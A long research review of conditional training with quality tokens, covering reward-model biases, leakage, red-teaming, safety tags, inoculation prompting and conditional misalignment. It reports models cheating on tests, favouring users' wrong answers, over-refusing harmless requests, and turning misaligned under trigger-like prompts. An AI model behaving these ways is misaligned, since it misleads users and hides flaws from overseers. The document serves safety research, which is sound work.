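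Whether the model learns the errors depends on their source. If they come from chance, such as an annotator's lapse of attention, nothing in the text predicts them, so the model can't learn them. In that case its text has an average quality of +2.4, and new ratings also average +2.4. But a classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors depend on the text and the model can learn them. The classifier that scored the training data would again give the model's text +3 on average, while a scorer with unrelated errors would give it +2.4.

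#### Errors with heavy tails

The fixed share of 20% depends on large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the scorer fails badly on 1% of texts, where the error's standard deviation is 5, and behaves as before on the rest.

| Requested score | Average quality, ordinary errors | Average quality, 1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| +3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| +4 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| +5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

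Nearly all texts scored +2 deserve that score, but the scorer has overrated about 97% of those scored +5, because errors that large are more common than truly outstanding texts. Asking for +5 instead of +2 therefore gives the user worse text.

A strict threshold has the same problem, because it has no upper limit. If every text scoring above +3 gets the positive token, about 44% of those texts are failures, and their average quality is 1.6, compared with 2.7 if the errors were ordinary. If the highest-scoring half of all texts gets the token, only 1% of them are failures. Gehrmann warns that scorers may approximate human preferences on common inputs but diverge from them on rare ones, where failures of this kind would matter.

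#### Errors that depend on a feature

A scorer's bias toward a feature makes that feature more common among high-scoring texts, whereas independent errors only make the token less informative. Suppose 20% of texts have a confident tone unrelated to their quality, and the scorer adds half a point for it on top of its ordinary errors. Confident texts then make up 34% of texts that score +2, 43% at +3 and 63% at +5. At any given score, confident texts are also 0.4 points worse on average than the others, because part of their score comes from their tone.

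Scores from reward models can have a further bias that the usual tests don't detect. Developers normally train these models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If a reward model adds three points to every answer about cooking, the extra points cancel within each pair, so neither training nor an accuracy test on pairs would reveal them. But a single threshold for all prompts would give the positive token to too many answers about cooking. Gehrmann notes that benchmarks for reward models mostly test which answer ranks higher and ignore whether the scores themselves are well calibrated. Developers can avoid the problem by comparing answers only with others to the same prompt, but ordinary pretraining text has no prompts to group it by.

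#### Scores beyond the training data

With numerical labels, users can request a score that no training text has. With ordinary errors, only about one text in 260,000 scores above +5, so a set of 10,000 almost certainly contains none. The training data doesn't determine how the model responds to such a request. It might write as it does for the highest score it has seen, or it might extend the trend from lower scores and exaggerate the features the scorer rewards along with quality. Users can't make such a request of a model with only a positive and a negative token, although strong guidance raises a similar problem.

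### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for biases of this kind. Four were recent, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The tests used questions with known answers in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. All five models had a length bias, though several of the newer ones penalized long answers instead of favoring them.

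All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Every model also scored a wrong answer higher when it was worded confidently than when it was worded with uncertainty. A positive token based on such scores would make a language model sound more certain, even when its answer was uncertain.

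The models' accuracy also varied by 2% to 28% when the correct answer was moved to different positions in a multiple-choice list.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to questions that a reward model had already judged correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. Allen AI's model favored 99.6% of correct suggestions but also 58% of wrong ones. In conditional training, such reward models would give the positive token to many answers that repeat a user's mistake.

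The last bias is a correlation between reward and the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a group of others, then compared this with the text's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A positive token could therefore partly represent the phrasing of one family of models.

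### Repairing the scorer

Researchers have tested fixes for several of these biases on reward models and in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. None of the studies described here trained a model with conditioning tokens. A fixed reward model should still assign better tokens, because the choice of token depends only on the reward model's score and the threshold.

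#### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models without retraining them. For the bias related to uncertainty, they gave a reward model pairs of answers that differed only in whether they expressed doubt. They averaged the model's internal activity separately for answers with and without doubt, took the difference as a direction, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its reward.

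This reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models. Afterwards, each model scored direct answers higher on questions it got right and uncertain answers higher on questions it got wrong. The same technique reduced position bias in three models. Combining the corrections for length, position and uncertainty lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The right correction strength varied between models. In a related test, the researchers labeled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the preferred label matched the reward model's accuracy. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

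Fein and colleagues could not use the technique to fix sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other harm. The models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so subtracting a single direction can't separate them.

In the test closest to conditional training, a reward model chose the best of 64 answers to arithmetic problems, which resembles using a threshold that accepts the top 1.6% of answers. After correction for length, the share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing a bias may improve quality only slightly.

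#### Changing the weight of training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model without collecting new pairs of answers. For each of about 74,500 existing pairs, they estimated how much extra weight on the pair would change the model's errors on a benchmark, a quantity called susceptibility. They then calculated weights that should reduce the model's reliance on length and formatting, and trained it again. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped which answer was labeled better.

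The RM-Bench benchmark has an easy set, where the correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the wrong one, and a hard set, where the reverse is true.

| RM-Bench set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Equal style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model gained 14.2 points on the hard set and lost almost as many on the easy one, as we would expect if it had stopped using a cue that helps on the easy set and misleads on the hard one. But the repair didn't make the model better at recognizing the correct answer when the answers had the same style. The researchers also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so these results don't come from an independent test.

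When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reduced the reward model's preference for long answers, they also made it worse at judging refusals. Some RM-Bench prompts touch on safety but deserve an answer, and the model's accuracy at preferring a full answer to a refusal on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2% in the easy set. They traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. Reducing the length preference had weakened the lesson that a refusal can be the wrong response. A positive token based on this reward model could teach a language model to refuse harmless requests.

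A later version with separate targets for each subject area gave a smaller gain of 10.2 points on the hard set but raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the earlier version.

#### Training on ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, studied how preference training itself creates biases. They analyzed methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In a simplified model where features have adjustable weights, they found two ways that training can give weight to a spurious feature. Better answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with the things that make an answer good and so help to predict which answer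 is better.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix either problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method that cancels the average difference in style between better and worse answers, but acknowledges that a feature can still gain weight through its correlation with factual content.

The remedy that Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. A random choice decides which answer counts as better. If m is the model's preference for one answer over the other, the average loss on a tie is

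−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is lowest at m = 0, so training pushes the model toward no preference. Since the two answers differ only in spurious features, the model has to give those features less weight.

*Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a post by the same researchers, describes an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model that recommends hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as the street number were almost perfectly correlated with these features.

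| Accuracy when the correlation is | Without ties | With 30% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% | 92% |
| Absent | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

The ties in this table differed strongly in the irrelevant details. With the same number of examples but ties that differed less, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 77%, so the contrast within the ties matters, not just the extra data.

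Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, developed an efficient way to choose useful ties. They first train a model without ties, then pick the ties on which it has the strongest preference. With 500 ties chosen this way in a similar hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a task where the number of emojis was the misleading feature, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

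Tie training, which uses pairs of equally good answers, doesn't correct wrong labels. If annotators prefer answers that merely look good, the model will still learn that preference from the ordinary pairs. Developers also need a way to tell that two answers are equally good, and the same bias can affect that judgment. All the language model tests used small models and features the researchers controlled.

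Developers could try something similar with conditioning tokens by randomly assigning them to texts that are equally good but differ in style. The effect would probably be weaker. A perfect learner reproduces the mixture in its training data, so if a feature is 1.5 times as common under the positive token and these ties make up 30% of the new corpus, the ratio falls only to about 1.35. This assumes that the ties have the feature and the positive token as often as the other texts do.

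### Weak labels and the choice of threshold

Developers often have to accept an imperfect scorer, so it matters how much its errors affect the trained model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this by removing medical knowledge from pretraining data. Their classifier labeled individual tokens as medical or not. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters that either did not learn to predict the medical tokens or had those tokens hidden from them. They tested filtering, not conditional training, but both depend on label quality.

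The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, filtering removed much less medical knowledge, and the first few added errors had the largest effect.

The harm random label errors do to a conditioning token depends on how common good text is. Suppose 5% of labels are flipped at random. If 94% of texts are good, bad texts make up only 0.3% of those with the positive token, but good texts make up 45% of those with the negative token. If the positive token is instead meant for the best 1% of texts, 84% of the texts that receive it are mislabeled. A positive token meant for only the best texts therefore needs much more accurate labels than one meant for most texts.

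A classifier can sometimes become more accurate than the labels it learns from. Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier, used it to label new data, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small one at classifying tokens, but consistently worse at classifying documents. Rathi and Radford also trained classifiers on data in which every token had the label of its whole sentence or document. These filtered only slightly worse than classifiers trained on labels for single tokens, so annotators may be able to judge whole documents even if the classifier will label smaller pieces.

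A lower threshold for removing text can partly compensate for a poor classifier. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered out and found that, in large enough models, removing more gave a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping the rest. Removing more also made the models worse at everything else, because the classifier removed more useful text by mistake.

In conditional training, developers can apply the same approach by giving the negative token to any doubtful text. The model should lose less general knowledge than it would with filtering, but a stricter threshold makes it learn to avoid more harmless text under the positive token. Before tightening the threshold, developers can have people rate a sample of the texts that would lose the positive token. If most of those texts are harmless, the stricter threshold will mainly teach the model to avoid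 whatever the scorer misjudges.

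## Undesired behavior under the positive token

*Leakage* is undesired behavior that appears even though nobody has supplied the negative token or asked for the behavior. A model trained with toxicity tokens, for example, may still write an insult when it starts from the positive token. This can happen for three reasons:

- The scorer missed some toxic text, so the positive token also marked toxic text in training.
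- The model hasn't fully learned the token, perhaps because it is small or saw too few examples.
- The prompt makes toxic text likely, for example because it is the first half of an insult.

### How much leakage to expect

Suppose 4% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic, and the scorer flags 80% of these and 2% of the harmless sentences. Out of 100,000 sentences, 800 toxic and 94,080 harmless ones get the positive token. A perfect learner given that token therefore writes a toxic sentence 0.84% of the time (800 / 94,880).

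If a prompt makes 60% of continuations toxic and the scorer's error rates stay the same, 12% of all continuations are toxic and pass, and 39.2% are harmless and pass. The perfect learner then writes toxic text 23% of the time under the positive token (12 / 51.2).

Both results follow from one formula, in which the odds are the toxic share divided by the harmless share:

odds with the token = odds without it × (pass rate of toxic text / pass rate of harmless text)

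The last factor is 0.20 / 0.98, so the token divides the odds of toxic text by 4.9 after any prompt. This lowers the frequency of toxic text by almost 80% when it is rare, but by only about 60% after the hostile prompt.

We can represent incomplete learning with a smaller factor. If the model has learned half the effect, meaning that two such tokens would equal one fully learned token, each token divides the odds by 2.2. The table also includes a stricter scorer, which catches 95% of toxic sentences but flags 10% of harmless ones.

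| Share of toxic output | No prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No token | 4% | 60% |
| Half-learned token | 1.8% | 40% |
| Fully learned token | 0.84% | 23% |
| Fully learned token, stricter scorer | 0.23% | 7.7% |

The prompt multiplies the leakage caused by scorer errors and imperfect training. If the scorer made no errors and the model learned perfectly, even the hostile prompt would cause no leakage, as long as some training text with a similar opening had received the positive token.

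If the scorer used in training also graded the output, the last two rows of the table would be zero, so the test could detect only incomplete learning.

Developers can instead filter an ordinary model's output, which doesn't depend on how well a model learns the token. Suppose a program draws continuations until one passes the scorer. The accepted continuations have the same distribution as a perfect learner's text under the positive token, including the toxic text the scorer misses. After the hostile prompt, 51% of continuations pass, so the program needs about two attempts on average. Welbl and colleagues used a version that accepts the first continuation with a toxicity score below 0.01, or returns the lowest-scoring one if none qualifies within a fixed number of attempts.

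### An early test on GPT-2

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested toxicity tokens on the smallest GPT-2. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, cut each in half, and used the first halves as prompts. For each prompt, they drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and checked whether Perspective API gave any of them a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

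The researchers further trained one model on documents that began with a toxic or non-toxic token, and put the non-toxic token before each prompt. They further trained another model on non-toxic documents only.

| Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| With the non-toxic token | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
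| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

This measure can hide large improvements after toxic prompts. A model that writes toxic text 23% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time will both almost certainly produce some in 25 attempts. But that doesn't explain the token's poor result here. If all toxic prompts were equally difficult, the figures in the last column would correspond to toxic text in 8.1%, 7.1% and 3.5% of single continuations. The token would have reduced toxic continuations by about an eighth, and training on non-toxic text would have reduced them by more than half.

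The comparison was uneven, however. The researchers added tokens to about 150,000 randomly chosen documents, and only 2.1% of the corpus had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. If they used that threshold to assign the tokens, they labeled only about 3,000 documents toxic and the other 98% non-toxic, so text under the non-toxic token was nearly the same as ordinary web text. The other model trained on a similar number of documents, but these were the least toxic 2% of the corpus, with a maximum score of 0.032.

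The labels also covered whole documents, while the test scored short continuations. A long document can score below 0.5 for toxicity and still contain an insult, so even a model that learned the labels perfectly could have produced toxic continuations under the non-toxic token.

The experiment of Korbak and colleagues differed in most of these respects, although the model was the same size.

| | Gehman and colleagues | Korbak and colleagues |
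|---|---|---|
| When training with tokens began | After pretraining | At the start of pretraining |
| Documents | About 150,000 | 1.95 million |
| Each token labels | A document | A sentence |
| Maximum toxicity for the positive token | Apparently 0.5 | 0.00056 |

The maximum scores come from different classifiers, but the gap is too large for the difference in classifiers to matter much. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence that a loose label added late in training has little effect, but it is weak evidence about tokens in general.

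Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective's ratings with their own. The two sets of ratings agreed on 88% of 100 web documents but on 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. A scorer may therefore make more errors on a model's output than on training text.

### When the prompt and the token conflict

A source token can also fail after a toxic prompt. Gao and colleagues found that a Wikipedia address made unprompted text less toxic. Gehman and colleagues saw a similar effect in CTRL when they used its Wikipedia code instead of its code for general web text. After toxic prompts, though, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 0.82 with the Wikipedia code and 0.85 with the web code. Wikipedia articles rarely continue from an insult, so the model had little training data that paired the Wikipedia code with one.

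Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of conflict more directly in *FAST*. They trained a model to write headlines for news articles, using a code to specify whether the headline should be short or long. A program assigned the codes by counting, so every training headline matched its code, and a perfect learner would always have obeyed it. But some kinds of article usually had long headlines. A classifier that read only the article correctly predicted whether its headline was short or long 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "long".

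The researchers then requested both headline lengths for each test article. The model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when it matched the length of the article's real headline, but only 64.1% of the time when it didn't. The labels contained no errors, so these failures must come from incomplete learning. The model had learned to rely partly on the article, and the code was least effective when the article suggested the other length.

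To correct this, Chai and colleagues had the model write a headline of the other length for each training article. They kept the headlines that matched the requested code and trained a new model on the enlarged set. On a test set with equal numbers of short and long headlines, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.5%. In a peer-review task, where nine codes represent the purpose of a sentence, it rose from 76.5% to 87.1%. Repeating rare combinations from the original data worked less well and lowered accuracy in the peer-review task to 71.2%.

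Developers could do the same for toxicity by generating continuations of hostile prompts, keeping those that pass the scorer, and training on them with the positive token. This would give the model examples of harmless text after a hostile opening. However, any toxic continuations the scorer missed would also be trained on with the positive token.

Prompt length may matter too. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes models trained on artificial languages with labels in front of the text. When given no label, these models were worse than models trained without labels at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, but about as good with a long one. A long hostile prompt may therefore counteract a positive token more than a short one would, although the study didn't test labels that contradict the prompt.

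Users also can't replace a trained token with an ordinary description. *RSA-Control* (2024) reports that GPT-2 became more toxic when a plain statement that the text was non-toxic came before a toxic prompt. This is probably because people often write such statements before text that readers might find toxic. A model without conditional training can therefore associate the phrase "non-toxic" with toxic text.

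### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means looking for inputs that make a model fail. Korbak and colleagues automated the search by having another language model write prompts likely to cause a given failure. In each round, they showed this second model some of the most successful earlier prompts, and it wrote more like them. The researchers ran ten rounds for each model and task, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

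On toxicity and personal information, the model with conditioning tokens scored up to ten times better than the ordinary model, even after ten rounds of prompt search. Using the tokens from the start of pretraining also helped. On personal information, a model trained this way took ten rounds to reach as bad a score as a model with tokens only in fine-tuning reached after one. But every model's scores kept getting worse without leveling off, so a longer search would probably have found worse prompts.

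Some results also reverse the pattern in the averages. The worst toxicity prompt for the ordinary model led to an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the model with tokens. On personal information, however, the worst prompt for the model with tokens scored 0.058, while the ordinary model's worst scored 0.036. These are extreme cases from a long search, so they are weak evidence of typical behavior.

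The position of the token may have contributed to the leakage. In training, each token applied to the sentence after it. In red-teaming, the program put the positive token before the adversarial prompt, so the token applied first to the attacker's words. The program blocked the negative token during the response, but each new sentence had a positive token only if the model generated one. Developers could insert a positive token at the start of every sentence of the response, which would match the training data more closely.

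Here too, the training scorer graded the responses, so the tenfold improvement leaves out any harmful responses that it misses.

### Training without imitation of bad text

One rival method was far more robust than conditional training on toxicity. Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary objective for good text, but for bad text it maximizes

log(1 − p(next token | context))

This lowers the probability of each token in the bad text. Even the prompt that led to the most toxic output from this model gave an average toxicity score of 0.008. But on personal information, it was the least robust of the models trained with feedback. The version trained against toxicity was also very poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

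Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object to conditioning tokens on principle. A model can follow a negative token only if it has learned to write bad text, and anyone who controls the model's input can then try to elicit it. With downloadable models, an attacker can supply the negative token.

An alternative is to keep bad text in the training data without teaching the model to write it. One version ignores the loss on tokens in toxic passages but still trains the model to predict the harmless text that follows, with the toxic passage as context. The other version applies the unlikelihood objective to the passages classified as toxic with the highest confidence.

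They tested both versions by continuing to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit threads with toxic content. Both resulting models produced much less toxic text than a model trained the ordinary way on the same data, and their internal activity was more useful for recognizing toxic comments.

The unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit posts less well, with a perplexity of 17.9 versus 17.1 for the version that ignored the loss. Penalizing toxic posts had apparently made the model avoid some of Reddit's ordinary language too. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model with conditioning tokens, so their experiment doesn't show which approach produces less toxic text after a hostile prompt.

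### Tagging only harmful text

Maini and colleagues use a safety tag that appears only in unsafe passages, which makes it a negative token without a positive counterpart. They tested inserting it at 3%, 5% and 10% of a passage's positions, and harmful requests succeeded least often at 5%.

The absence of tags can then act as a positive token. If each position in an unsafe passage has a 5% chance of a tag, the chance that 20 positions contain none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For 100 positions, it is 0.6%. Safe passages never contain a tag, so a perfect learner would become more certain that a passage is safe the longer it continues without one. A long prompt without tags could therefore make unsafe text less likely, even if the prompt is harmful. Nobody has tested whether real models learn this.

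Besides relying on the absence of tags, the method uses the researchers' search procedure, Safe Beam Search. At every step of generation, this procedure discards the half of the candidate texts after which the tag is most probable.

A perfect learner would assign the tag a probability equal to 0.05 times the probability that the text is unsafe. A tag probability of 3% would mean a 60% chance that the text is unsafe, so ranking texts by tag probability also ranks them by risk.

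The search compares candidates with each other and has no fixed limit on risk. If 60 of 100 candidates are unsafe and the search keeps 50, then 10 of those it keeps are unsafe even if the model ranks them perfectly. If all 100 are unsafe, so are all 50 that it keeps. The search also can't avoid a kind of harmful text that the scorer failed to tag in training.

#### What the tag contributes

Maini and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests. They judged compliance with a classifier that had not labeled the training data, so the test can detect some of the scorer's mistakes. Before any fine-tuning, the compliance rate was 44% for an ordinary model and 11% for one trained with the full set of safety measures. After fine-tuning that included examples of refusals, both rates were close to zero. The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models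 again on harmless arithmetic problems.

The full set includes a lot of rewritten data, so the fall from 44% to 11% doesn't measure the effect of the tag. The results after the arithmetic fine-tuning better separate the effects of the measures. Each of the three rows beginning with "plus" adds data to the row above it.

| Pretraining data | Tag | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | None | 38.8% |
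| Original web text | In fine-tuning only | About 30% |
| Safest web text only | None | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten unsafe text | None | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | None | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | None | 20.0% |
| All of the above data | In pretraining, with search | 8.4% |

The tag and the search together account for the last 11.6 points of the fall. The table has no row for the tag in pretraining without the search, so we can't divide those points between them. It also has no row for original web text with the tag in pretraining. The tag might work less well on that text alone, because the model learns from the extra data what a safe answer looks like once the search has ruled out the unsafe ones.

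*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) may help explain why training on only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%. Models pretrained on more toxic text wrote more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other features. This made toxicity easier to suppress later, though past some point more toxic data could make suppression harder. A negative token depends on the same kind of distinction, so it may need a fair amount of bad text to work well.

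### When to start tagging

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses the same measures but varies when they begin. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models received the measures starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth never received them. Each model trained only on safe text until the measures began. The table gives the starting point that produced the safest model.

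| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning with refusals | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After arithmetic fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with optimized suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The search generally worked best when the model had seen the tag from the beginning, as we would expect if the search depends on predicting the tag accurately. Consistent with this explanation, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity separated safe from unsafe text most accurately when tagging began at 0%, and timing mattered less for models trained without the tag.

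A more accurate tag alone can't explain the last row, which covers optimized suffixes. An optimized suffix is a string of tokens that a program adds to a request and adjusts until the model complies. The search worked much better against these attacks when tagging started late, which the researchers call surprising.

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. It also answered 6.0% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for the model that had safety measures from the start. That model had also seen the most rewritten text and refusals, so differences between starting points don't come from timing alone. But the model with the earliest start wasn't the safest in every test, which suggests that the amount of safety data wasn't the only factor either.

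### Over-refusal

A model can reduce leakage by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful or concern controversial subjects. Their safety measures didn't seem to increase refusals, and their model gave somewhat more helpful answers than the ordinary model. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

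The later study used everyday instructions and found that the effect depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, models that received the safety measures early complied slightly more often. With Safe Beam Search, they refused slightly more often, but a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful. Some failures in that test occurred because the model produced the tag itself, which ended the answer. A developer could replace such an answer with a standard refusal, but a user with a harmless request would still get no help.

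The scorer also affects this trade-off. Maini and colleagues rated each text with two classifiers and used the higher of the two risk scores, to miss as little unsafe text as possible. This also raised the scores of some harmless text. One language model they tried and rejected as a scorer gave a risk score of 4 out of 5 to an article about motorized sunglasses. The article joked about a "massive glowing ball" in the sky, and the model's output listed self-harm and radiation exposure as the risks. If such text gets the tag in pretraining, the search will steer away from harmless answers that resemble it.

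## Undesired behavior triggered by prompts that resemble the training context

Leakage can also occur without scorer errors or hostile prompts. Training shows a model which texts carry a marker, but not what the marker is meant to cover. If every text with the negative token also has some other feature, the model can predict bad text from that feature as well as from the token, and the feature can then act as a negative token itself.

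Suppose every training example with the negative token is an insecure program and every example with the positive token is ordinary chat. A model could fit this data equally well by relying on the token or on the coding format.

| Request | In the training set? | Output if the model relies on the token | Output if it relies on the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, positive token | Yes | Good | Good |
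| Code, negative token | Yes | Bad | Bad |
| Code, positive token | No | Good | Bad |
| Chat, negative token | No | Bad | Good |

The predictions differ only for combinations missing from the training set, so the training loss doesn't determine which cue the model uses. A real model may rely on both. A request for code would then make bad output more likely even with the positive token, although the scorer labeled every text correctly.

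Most of the evidence on this problem comes from chat models fine-tuned with labels in plain language.

### Inoculation prompting

An inoculation prompt asks for the undesired trait in the training examples. It is in effect a negative label written in plain language, and developers leave it out when they use the model. Two groups introduced the method independently in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on solutions to arithmetic problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to write both in Spanish and in capitals. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the fine-tuned model answered general questions in English, though still often in capitals.

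In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model only on programs that cheat by returning the answer needed to pass a single visible test. They added a request for such cheating to every example. The resulting model cheated less than one trained without the request. With two of the four wordings of the request they tried, it also wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning.

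Both groups explain this by saying that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Zhang and colleagues explained the effect of a fixed prefix in much the same way. Wichers and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring how strongly each prompt brought out the trait before training. In four of five cases, this correlated with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts brought out the trait.

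Inoculation, unlike training with quality tokens, often puts the same prompt on every training example, and users supply no marker after training. Wichers and colleagues point out that token-based methods need labels for individual outputs, while inoculation needs only a description of the fault. But without such labels, the training data contains no examples of how the model should behave when the prompt is absent.

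Another experiment by Tan and colleagues is closer to training with a quality token. Half of the solutions were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones carried the prompt. A model fine-tuned without any prompts answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The model fine-tuned with the prompt on the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

### Conditional misalignment

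Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers usually test for it by asking the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and using another language model to judge the answers.

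Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) studied three common ways to keep bad training data from causing misalignment: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but the models still showed some when prompts contained cues from the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

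For the first method, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat. They then asked the models the eight questions with and without a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. It did not mention security or ask for anything harmful.

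| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain the result. Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% by adding chat data made little difference for GPT-4o. This makes sense if the model had learned to associate the coding format with bad behavior, since the chat data contained no examples of good behavior in that format that could weaken the association.

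The researchers found a similar pattern when the good and bad examples were of the same kind. They fine-tuned the models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it did give some when they mentioned the sea:

- 4.3% when the user asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry
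- 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip
- 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures

These rates are much lower than those for insecure code, but the questions had nothing to do with recipes. Larger shares of poisonous recipes raised the rates and also led to some misalignment in answers to the ordinary questions, especially with GPT-4.1.

Training on good data afterwards worked better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Under the coding prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, though this was about ten times the rate without the prompt. So developers who have already trained a model on bad data can greatly weaken a trigger this way, but not remove it.

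### Harmless and opposite prompts as triggers

We might expect an inoculated model to misbehave when given its inoculation prompt, since training paired that prompt with bad behavior. It is more surprising when a harmless prompt has the same effect.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The highest rate of misaligned answers under any test prompt, including the inoculation prompt itself, was 31%. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated this way.

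The shared feature may be the form of these prompts. Each is a short statement of what the model is or does, and every insecure program in training followed a statement like that. The model had no examples showing that the insecure code depended on the word "malicious" rather than the words "You are".

Another experiment used 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked for their own name in a particular format. The researchers also trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of these gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the successfully inoculated models gave it nearly every time.

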